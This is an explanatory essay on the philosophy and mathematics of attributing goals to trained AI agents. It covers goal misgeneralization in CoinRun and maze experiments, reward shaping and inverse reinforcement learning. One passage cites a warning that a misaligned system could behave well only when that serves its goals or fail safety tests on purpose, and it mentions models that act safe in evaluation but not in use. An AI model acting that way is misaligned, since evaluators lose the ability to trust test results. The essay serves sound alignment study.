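# What an AI agent's goal is: dispositional, representational and functionalist accounts

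## The question and an example

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour is directed at. Researchers who correctly identify an agent's goal can predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. They also need to know a system's goals to judge whether it is aligned, which means, roughly, that its goals are the ones its designers intended. When a programmer has written the objective into the code, researchers can look it up there. A neural network that learned its behaviour by trial and error contains no such line of code, and researchers and philosophers disagree about what would make it true that the network has one goal rather than another.

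A small agent learns to run through mazes. The walls differ from maze to maze, but a piece of cheese always lies in the top-right corner, and the agent earns a point for getting there. After enough practice, it takes a short route from any starting square. An observer who wants to name its goal has two obvious candidates, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner". Every move the agent has made fits both. More practice in mazes of the same kind would not help the observer choose between them, because the cheese would always be in that corner.

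One natural response is that we do not yet know which goal the agent has, but can find out by putting the cheese in the bottom-left corner and watching the agent. This is a case of *underdetermination*, meaning that the available evidence fits several goal attributions, so an observer cannot tell which is right.

The other response is that there may be no right answer. Suppose that no part of the network stands for the cheese as distinct from the corner, and that when someone moves the cheese, the agent heads for the cheese in some mazes, heads for the corner in others, and wavers between them in the rest. An observer who recorded all of this would still have no ground for saying that the goal had been the cheese all along. Philosophers would call this *indeterminacy*, meaning that no fact, observed or not, makes one of the attributions right, so an engineer would have no true goal to find.

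Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the everyday statement "it pursues a goal" can mean either that assuming the goal predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations with high accuracy, or that we know so little about the agent that a goal is the best model we have, accurate or not. An observer who has seen only the maze agent's training runs cannot tell which meaning applies.

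### Some terms

The maze agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* in return, and changes so as to collect more of it. Here the reward is one for reaching the cheese and zero otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its probability of each action in each situation. The *training distribution* is the set of mazes it meets in training and how often each kind appears. A maze with the cheese in an unusual place is outside that distribution, or "out of distribution".

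The agent is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate results the network computes as it turns a picture of a maze into a move, so they differ with every picture.

A *disposition* is a fact about what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the maze agent may be disposed to run past the cheese if it is moved, even if nobody ever moves it. An agent's *behavioural profile* is the set of all its dispositions to act, over every possible input. A *representation* is an internal state that is about something, can be wrong about it, and is useful to the system because of what it is about.

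Researchers who look for representations have two main tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the cheese is to the left. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes on a language model that was navigating a grid, and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and its destination. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test that with an *intervention*, in which they change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

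With the notion of reward in hand, the trouble with the cheese mazes has an exact statement, which comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat a goal simply as a reward function. Let $R$ reward reaching the cheese and $\tilde{R}$ reward reaching the corner, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward, discounted for delay, that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$ when $R$ hands out the points. A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the corner is also best for the cheese:

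$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Any maze with the cheese in the corner meets this condition, so no reward the agent collects there can count against heading for the corner. Adding a few distinguishing mazes doesn't help much. Real training finds policies that are close to the best possible, say within a margin $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then some policy within that margin heads for the corner when the mazes change. The proof shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which solutions the learning method favours, and experiments are needed to determine that.

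*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the same ambiguity for agents in general. In its example, an agent learns to predict whether computer code is correct, and goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training lead to different behaviour on adversarial code.

### The CoinRun experiment

The maze agent has a real precedent in CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin.

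Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw that the coin's fixed position left it unclear which goal an agent would learn. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin in its usual place, and then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, but often it missed it and carried on to the end of the level. The team concluded that the agent had kept its skills but had learned a proxy, "reach the far right end of the level", instead of the objective they had rewarded. A revised version of the paper, with Langosco as first author, was published in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its title gave the standard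 name to cases where an agent still acts competently in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

They also tested how stable the failure was by training a series of agents with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. They then tested each agent on levels where the coin's position was always random, counting how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately. That failure to collect the coin before the end became rarer as the share of random placements in training rose, and 2 percent was enough for most of the improvement.

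How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether the coin is its goal. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, their standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude script that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also watched the agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind the agent. This behaviour is much better evidence of the agent's goal than the percentage, because the two candidate goals, getting the coin and moving right, called for opposite moves there.

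Koch and colleagues ran the same kind of test in other games, including mazes with the cheese always at the top right, where the result matched CoinRun. In one variant, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. The training rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning method or the network's design.

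Their messiest case is a game in which the agent collects keys and spends them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Koch and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". It could also be described as "collect all the keys, then open the chests", or "go to anything that looks like a key". Each description captures part of what the agent did, and it is not obvious that one of them must be correct.

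CoinRun is a clearer example, but Koch and colleagues still describe the proxy sometimes as "move right" and sometimes as reaching the end of the level, and the two are equivalent in an ordinary level.

These are old results from small networks; each training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Later work confirmed the effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the CoinRun failure and found that varying the coin's position within just the rightmost fifth of the level during training produced an agent that coped with coins anywhere. The 2 percent figure did not carry over to other games. In a maze where the cheese usually lies in one corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training still produced corner-seekers until about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese usually sits on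 a dish, about 1 percent was enough. Training methods that focus on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score needed fewer exceptions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to predict an agent's behavior in unfamiliar environments from its training alone, using data from more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

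There is also some evidence about what the CoinRun agent represents. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to get such an agent to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar levels. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this happened because the internal state does not represent the coin at all.

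### Three accounts of having a goal

When Koch and colleagues say that their agent learned the wrong objective, they are using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective is useful for predicting its behaviour. They say explicitly that they do not assume the agent represents the objective internally. Someone who thinks a goal is a kind of internal state could accept all their observations and still reply that they had shown where the agent runs, but not what its goal is or whether it has one.

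This disagreement is about what the word "goal" picks out, and there are three main positions:

- On the *dispositional account*, to have a goal is to have a behavioural profile of a certain shape.
- On the *representational account*, to have a goal is to have an internal state that represents it and drives behaviour.
- On the *functionalist account*, to have a goal is to be in a state, however realised, that plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and actions.

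For the maze agent, a dispositionalist asks where it would run in every possible maze, built or not. A representationalist asks whether something in the network represents the cheese or the corner and steers the agent there. A functionalist also looks at the network's inner workings, but only at what they do, and so does not require a distinct internal symbol for the cheese or the corner.

The choice of account matters most to someone who has to certify a system as aligned, because it determines what they must show. Suppose an inspector has to certify that the maze agent pursues cheese. If a goal is a behavioural profile, a thousand good runs don't settle what the agent would do in mazes outside the sample. If a goal is a representation, the inspector has to look inside the network, and might find a state that stands for the corner before the agent has ever run to the wrong place. But the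 inspector might also find nothing, and would then have to decide whether the tools had missed the goal or the agent had none. In either case, the agent could still run past the cheese. If a goal is a causal role, a probe that reads off the position of the corner is not enough, and the inspector has to intervene on the network to learn which states play that role.

Good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence about an agent's goals on some of these accounts than on others. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well whenever that served those goals, or fail a safety test on purpose. A dispositionalist can take this warning seriously, but has to define the misalignment by what the system would do in other circumstances. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that look safe and truthful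 in evaluation but behave differently in use because of hidden correlations in the training environment, even though the reward was correct.

There may sometimes be no fact about which goal an agent has. A certificate that names a goal would then be neither true nor false, and the inspector would have to certify something else, such as limits on what the agent will do.

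## Goals that are unknown and goals that are indeterminate

The claim that there is no fact about which goal an agent has is much stronger than the claim that nobody knows which goal it has. Philosophers worked out what defending the stronger claim would require mainly by arguing about translation.

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) would fit equally well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage. Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but translate some sentences in incompatible ways, and that no fact would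 make one of these manuals the correct one.

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, replied to the many readers who hoped to defeat this doctrine by settling what "gavagai" refers to. He said that the rabbit was only an illustration and that the real argument started from physics. A physical theory goes beyond the observations people have made so far, so a later observation may conflict with it. It also goes beyond all past and future observations, because an event that would have refuted it may happen unobserved. Quine held that it goes beyond even all *possible* observations, because two theories can contradict each other and still agree on everything that anyone could have observed at any place and time. This is an extreme kind of underdetermination, but not yet indeterminacy.

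Now let A and B be two such theories, and suppose a linguist wants to know which of them a foreign physicist believes. The linguist has already matched up the two languages' sentences about observable events, but could translate the physicist's theoretical sentences as either A or B, with each translation a little awkward in different places. Showing the physicist new data wouldn't help, since A and B fit all data equally well. Asking wouldn't help either, because the linguist could translate the answers both ways. Even a linguist who is quite sure that A is true could still translate the physicist as believing either theory. For this reason Quine called the indeterminacy of translation "additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

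Noam Chomsky, in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions", saw nothing in the indeterminacy of translation beyond the ordinary underdetermination of theories by evidence. Linguists' theories go beyond their evidence, as all theories do, and physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about physics. McGinn defends this position in *Determinacy of Translation* by pointing out that our observations are consistent with space being Einsteinian whenever we test it and Newtonian the rest of the time, but that this is no reason to think space is indeterminate between the two. McGinn adds that indeterminacy is even less credible for minds than for physics, because we also have a first-person perspective on our minds.

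That last point does not help with the maze agent, which cannot tell us anything about itself. The rest of the objection is a good one against anyone who argues directly from "all the behaviour fits both goals" to "there is no fact about the goal", since there may be relevant facts that are not about behaviour. Quine answered this too, by denying that the problem was one of hidden facts that brain physiology might uncover. He thought it reasonable to expect a distinctive physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction we can express in mental vocabulary. Martin and Smith (1974) distinguish the thesis that getting from observation to theory involves guesswork from the metaphysical thesis that a translation is correct only relative to a manual. Chomsky's objection would leave Quine with only the first thesis.

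This argument tends to stall when it is about human speakers, because nobody can inspect a brain in enough detail, but researchers can read and change any weight in a trained network. If two goals predict the same behaviour everywhere, researchers can at least ask whether anything inside the network makes one attribution true and the other false. If they find something that does, Chomsky's diagnosis fits, and if there is nothing to find, Quine's does.

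### Radical interpretation

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker starting from nothing. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), he pointed out that the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. He compared this to a difficulty about belief and desire in decision theory. Someone who turns down a bet may not want the prize, or may not expect to win it. The maze agent raises the same difficulty. If it runs to an empty corner, one could say that it wants the corner, or that it wants the cheese and believes the cheese is there.

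Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. These facts, which Lewis labels P, include Karl's movements, the particles that make up his body, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Lewis wanted to know how P makes it true that Karl has these desires and not others, rather than how anyone would actually work them out. He assumed that nothing else could make it true, so that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins". On this definition, ignorance cannot be mistaken for indeterminacy, because the interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl.

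P by itself says nothing about desires, so the interpreter also needs principles that connect the two. Lewis proposed six, four of which concern language. The two that could apply to an agent that does not speak are these:

- The *Principle of Charity*: represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, with allowances for the mistakes we would have made ourselves if our evidence and training had been like his.
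- The *Rationalization Principle*: attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. In decision-theoretic terms, his actual behaviour should have the highest expected utility of the alternatives open to him.

Lewis regarded these as among the common-sense platitudes that implicitly define the words "belief" and "desire", rather than as discoveries about people. A state that fit none of them would therefore not be a desire.

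Lewis accepted that the meanings of the parts of sentences may be indeterminate even when the truth conditions of whole sentences are fixed, which is roughly the "gavagai" case. He also accepted that perhaps no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

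He called this refusal a "credo", and it is more plausible for Karl than for a neural network. We are confident that people mostly have definite desires, so when a theory of desire fails to settle what Karl wants, it makes sense to think the theory is at fault. Nobody has comparable reason to be confident that a network trained on mazes wants one definite thing. The agent that hoarded useless keys looks more like the compulsive thief, because several descriptions fit it, each imperfectly.

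In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best but conflict with each other, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. We can still talk about his desires by counting only the ones all the tied schemes give him, or, "more daringly", by counting every desire that any of them gives him. For the key-collecting agent, the cautious option would give a goal that includes picking up keys but leaves open what the keys are for.

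### A ladder of facts

Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts at once, whereas people who study an AI agent usually learn them in stages. The accounts of what a goal is differ on the stage at which these people have every fact that could bear on the agent's goal.

| Kind of fact | For the maze agent | Who says the facts about goals end here |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The runs that someone has recorded | None of the three accounts |
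| The whole behavioural profile | What it would do in every possible maze, built or not | The dispositional account |
| Internal workings | Its weights and activations, and what would happen if someone changed them | The functionalist account in its usual form, and the representational account if what a state is about depends only on the system itself |
| Training history and surroundings | The mazes and rewards it was trained on, and other agents of its kind | The representational account if what a state is about depends on its origins, and Lewis's version of functionalism |

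Lewis's functionalism is in the last row because of an argument about pocket calculators in the 1983 postscripts. In one mass-produced model, a particular hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in the machine. One calculator has a manufacturing defect, so the state doesn't do this job in it. Lewis holds that the defective calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because that is the right interpretation for calculators of its kind. Similarly, he holds that Karl's desires depend to a limited extent on how similar states work in other people.

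For AI, this would mean that an engineer could know everything about one network and still have to look at others to work out its goal. It is unclear whether those others should be copies with the same weights, networks with the same design trained on the same mazes, or all maze-running networks. Lewis admitted that indeterminacy also arises when it is unclear which kind an individual belongs to and the choice affects the interpretation.

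*Interpretationism*, the view that a system has the beliefs and goals that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour gives it, does not fit neatly into any row. Dennett's version relies on patterns in behaviour. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) summarises it as the view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well a given observer can predict the system by treating it as one is an objective matter. In Lewis's 1974 version, the interpreter has the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted, including facts about his brain. But Lewis's preferred method for finding Karl's beliefs and desires uses only his behaviour and the evidence he has met in his life. That method would assign the same desires to two people with the same behaviour and evidence, even if their brains worked very differently.

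We can use the ladder to tell unknown goals from indeterminate ones. If two observers disagree about where the agent would run once someone moved the cheese, they only lack evidence. On every account of goals, they could get some by running the network on a picture of a maze with the cheese moved.

Suppose instead that they agree about what the agent would do in every possible maze, but one says its goal is to be on the cheese's square and the other says its goal is to get away from all the other squares. A dispositionalist will say these are two descriptions of one goal. A representationalist can still ask whether the network contains a state that stands for the cheese's square or one that stands for the squares to avoid. The mathematics of reinforcement learning provides precise examples of this disputed kind of case.

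### Rewards that differ only on paper

Suppose, as is common in reinforcement learning, that a goal is simply a reward function. Let $R(s,s')$ be the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward counts $\gamma$ times as much for each step the agent has to wait for it. Now choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward:

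$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the same policies are best under $R'$ as under $R$. They were studying reward shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant target. Careless shaping changes what the learner does. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a 1998 attempt to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Potentials avoid this because the agent loses any gain in potential when it returns.

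A corridor of three squares, A, B and C, is enough to see how it works. The agent starts at A and has to move to a neighbouring square at each step, and the episode ends at C. Entering C earns 1 point and every other move earns nothing. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and set $\Phi(B)=5$ and $\Phi(A)=\Phi(C)=0$. The new rewards are then:

- for entering B from A, $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$
- for entering C from B, $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$
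- for going back from B to A, $0 + 0 - 5 = -5$

The route A-B-C has the same value under both rewards, $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ under the old one and $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$ under the new one, although someone who saw only these numbers might think that the agent likes B and dislikes C. Running back and forth between A and B forever has a value of zero under both, since under the new reward each round trip from A adds 4.5 and then subtracts $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The penalty for leaving B one step later always cancels the bonus for entering it.

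From B, going straight to C is worth 1 under the old reward and −4 under the new one. Going back to A first is worth 0.81 and −4.19, respectively. Both options drop by 5, the potential of B, so the agent's choice does not change. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so the ranking of bad policies stays the same too. An agent that makes mistakes less often when it would lose more reward by making them would therefore make the same mistakes under both rewards.

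Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any change to the reward function apart from adding potentials and multiplying all rewards by a positive number may alter which policy is best, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task.

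On the dispositional account, then, there is no fact about whether the agent values entering C at 1 or at −4. This is harmless, because all the reward functions in the family rank courses of action in the same way, and it is natural to say that they express a single goal, which is to get to C quickly. Lewis similarly chose an arbitrary zero point and unit for the strength of Karl's desires.

Someone who looks inside the agent may be able to say more. Suppose that one agent contains an explicit list of the old rewards, another contains a list of the new ones, and each uses its list to plan ahead. An engineer then changes the discount factor in both from 0.9 to 0.5. The agent with the old list still goes from A to B to C. The agent with the new list moves back and forth between A and B forever, because from B doing so is worth about −3.67, while entering C is worth −4. Before the change, no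 maze or picture would have made the two agents behave differently, but they respond differently to the same internal change. On a representational or functionalist account, this difference could make it true that one of them had the goal $R$ and the other the goal $R'$.

A learned agent need not contain any such list, and its training history may not determine its goal either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that does not, but whose initial estimates of each action's value already include the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Only the record of the rewards they received would distinguish them. If the rewards an agent received in training are part of what determines its goal, these learners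 have different goals even though they behave the same way.

### Wanting the cheese and hating the cheese

Potentials leave the agent's target unchanged, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an ambiguity that can turn the target into its opposite. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes someone's actions and estimates the reward function behind them. Most such programs assume that the person acts optimally, or does so with some random noise. People have systematic biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption.

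They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's mistakes and biases. The policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. For any planner $p$ there is a negative planner $-p$, which does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite: $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows immediately that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

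A maze agent that wants to reach the cheese and plans well makes the same moves as one that wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy and can predict every action. The natural remedy, preferring simpler explanations, doesn't help either, because $-p$ and $-R$ are about as simple as $p$ and $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and adding a couple of minus signs to a program for $p$ and $R$ gives one for $-p$ and $-R$.

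They also show that some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest possible one. One combines a zero reward with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does with a planner that greedily takes the best immediate reward. Any correct explanation contains enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The absurd explanations add almost nothing to that description. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is the shortest.

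Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that a full account of a person would have to specify the exact size of every bias in every situation, and that people from different cultures, or even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational. These arguments are much weaker for a maze agent. If it navigates almost perfectly, the shortest description of its policy may well be "take the shortest route to the cheese". But the sensible explanation would then only be as simple as the absurd ones, so we still couldn't identify it by its simplicity.

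This could show either that we don't know the agent's goal or that it has no particular goal. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if a person has a genuine reward function, which an observer can find only with "normative assumptions" that no observation supports. For Lewis, by contrast, it is part of the meaning of "desire" that an interpreter must represent the agent as rational, so an interpreter who says that the agent hates the cheese and always aims for what it likes least would be misusing the word.

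This rules out the cheese-hating agent, but not the agent whose only desire is to do whatever it does. That agent is perfectly rational, since everything it does maximises its reward. Lewis could use the Principle of Charity to rule out this desire for Karl, because no one we would recognise as a person has desires like that, but it is much harder to say what a maze-running network ought to desire. A dispositionalist who wants there to be a fact about the agent's goal therefore needs a further restriction, such as requiring goals to be about outcomes. Without one, the agent's behavioural profile doesn't determine its goal, and on a purely dispositional account there would then be no fact about what the goal is.

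A representationalist can treat part of the problem as ordinary ignorance. A network that compares possible routes to the cheese works differently from one that stores a separate response for every maze, and researchers could look for the difference. The minus signs are harder to deal with. Programmers can write the same planning program to maximise a reward or minimise a cost, and finding the stored numbers would not tell us whether they are rewards or costs. This is easier for functionalists, because they define a desire by what it does. If a state regularly makes the agent do what will get it to the cheese, that state is a desire for the cheese, whatever sign its numbers have.

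### What experiments can identify

Despite these ambiguities, Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under favourable conditions, an experimenter can learn almost everything about an agent's goals from its behaviour. They assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment and has a single reward function, which depends only on the state it arrives in. They also assume that the experimenter sees the agent's entire policy and can choose, without restriction, where each action leads from each state.

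Their procedure has two stages. The experimenter first puts states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state, which shows which one it values more. One experiment can test many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar process of elimination finds the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent's choice changes shows where the state's value lies between those of the worst and best states. For $d$ states and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

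They also give a more realistic example in which the experimenter can only build walls. An agent takes the shortest route to square x from everywhere in a grid. It might value only x, or also a square y that happens to lie on a shortest route. Adding walls can show which is true. In one layout, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so y must have some value of its own. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 for at least one square.

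Most of an observer's uncertainty after a single maze is therefore ignorance that further experiments could remove, which Amin and Singh call *experimental unidentifiability*. They call ambiguity that no experiment can remove *representational unidentifiability*. For example, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes behaviour. On the dispositional account, there is no fact about which of these versions is the agent's, and this is harmless. Experiments can also never rule out that the reward is the same everywhere, because an agent indifferent to every outcome may happen to act exactly as a cheese-seeking agent would. A dispositionalist would dismiss this possibility, since an agent that would go after the cheese under all conditions has the cheese as its goal. A representationalist might take it seriously if nothing inside the agent ranked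 one state above another.

Amin and Singh's assumptions exclude the corridor's shaped rewards, so those rewards are not a counterexample to the theorem. The reward functions they consider must give C a single number, but the shaped reward for entering C is −4 from B and would be 1 from A if someone opened a door directly from A to C. The result also depends on the experimenter's list of states. If the list includes only the agent's square and not the cheese's location, no series of experiments can identify cheese as the goal.

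Arghal and colleagues doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold for agents built from language models. The theorem requires an agent that maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and experimenters who can put it in any environment they need. More data would not solve the problem of imperfect generalisation. Suppose that an agent runs to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, with no consistent trade-off between them. Experiments would eliminate reward functions until only those that value every state equally were left. An observer who trusted the method would conclude that the agent does not care where it goes, even though it runs to a particular place each time. On the dispositional account, such an agent has no reward function of this kind for further experiments to discover. More environments also cannot resolve the ambiguity between rational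 and anti-rational planners, which Amin and Singh remove by assuming that the agent is rational.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

In practice, researchers can test an agent in only some environments and have to predict what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits of such predictions. They assume that an agent has a world model, a set of assumptions about what causes what, and picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was trained.

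In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the system cannot see, and blood pressure also affects how they do. Two of the types have blood pressure at level 1, and the other three have it at level 0. The system has learned correctly how often each treatment works. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everybody's blood pressure at level 1. Nobody has seen how the three types with the other blood pressure respond under those conditions, so two world models can agree on all the training data and disagree about them. This table shows the probability of a good outcome:

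| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, on one model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, on the other model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI system with one model would keep prescribing treatment 1, while a system with the other would switch to treatment 0. Both systems have the same goal for their patients and have behaved the same way so far.

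Bellot and colleagues derive exact limits on how far such models can disagree. In this simple case, an observer can be certain that the AI prefers treatment 1 in the new conditions only if

$$P_1(z, \text{good}) + P_0(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

where $z$ is the new fixed blood pressure, $P_1(z,\text{good})$ is the probability in training that a patient on treatment 1 had that blood pressure and did well, and $P_0(z,\text{bad})$ is the probability that a patient on treatment 0 had it and did badly. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2, so the condition fails. The condition can hold only if the new situation was already common in training. Otherwise one can always construct a model on which all the unobserved cases favour the other treatment. The behavioural data do still narrow things down somewhat. The AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, when without any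 data it could have been anything from −1 to 1.

Observing the agent in several environments tightens the limits. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much behaviour they have recorded.

On all three accounts, there is a fact here that the observer doesn't know. The competing hypotheses make different predictions about an untried input, and what the AI would do there is part of its behavioural profile. Bellot and colleagues use the world model as a mathematical description of the AI's behaviour, without claiming that it exists as a separate component inside the AI, so their limits hold whatever the system's internal design. They also make the generous assumption that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. When they drop this assumption and suppose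 that the AI has learned some proxy instead, nothing follows about its choices in new conditions unless the observer knows how closely the proxy matched the intended measure in training. If the AI counts at least 90 percent of the good outcomes as good, the guaranteed lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

The medical example also shows the risk of inferring goals from surprising behaviour. A doctor who saw the AI switch to treatment 0 might conclude that it had been pursuing something other than the patients' health, when it had only made a different assumption about blood pressure. The behaviour of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin can be explained in the same two ways. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have been trying to get the coin while assuming that the coin was at the end, whatever the screen showed. If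 these two hypotheses agree about every possible level, then on the dispositional account neither is more correct than the other. On the representational account one could be, and the evidence from Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues that such an agent does not represent the coin would count against the hypothesis that it wanted the coin and was wrong about where it was.

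## Goals as dispositions to behave

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the dispositional account its best-known form in *Inquiry* (1984), where he defined desire and belief as a pair. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote both definitions while arguing that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. In slightly different words, they are:

- An agent desires P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to bring P about, supposing that all its beliefs were true.
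- An agent believes P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs were true.

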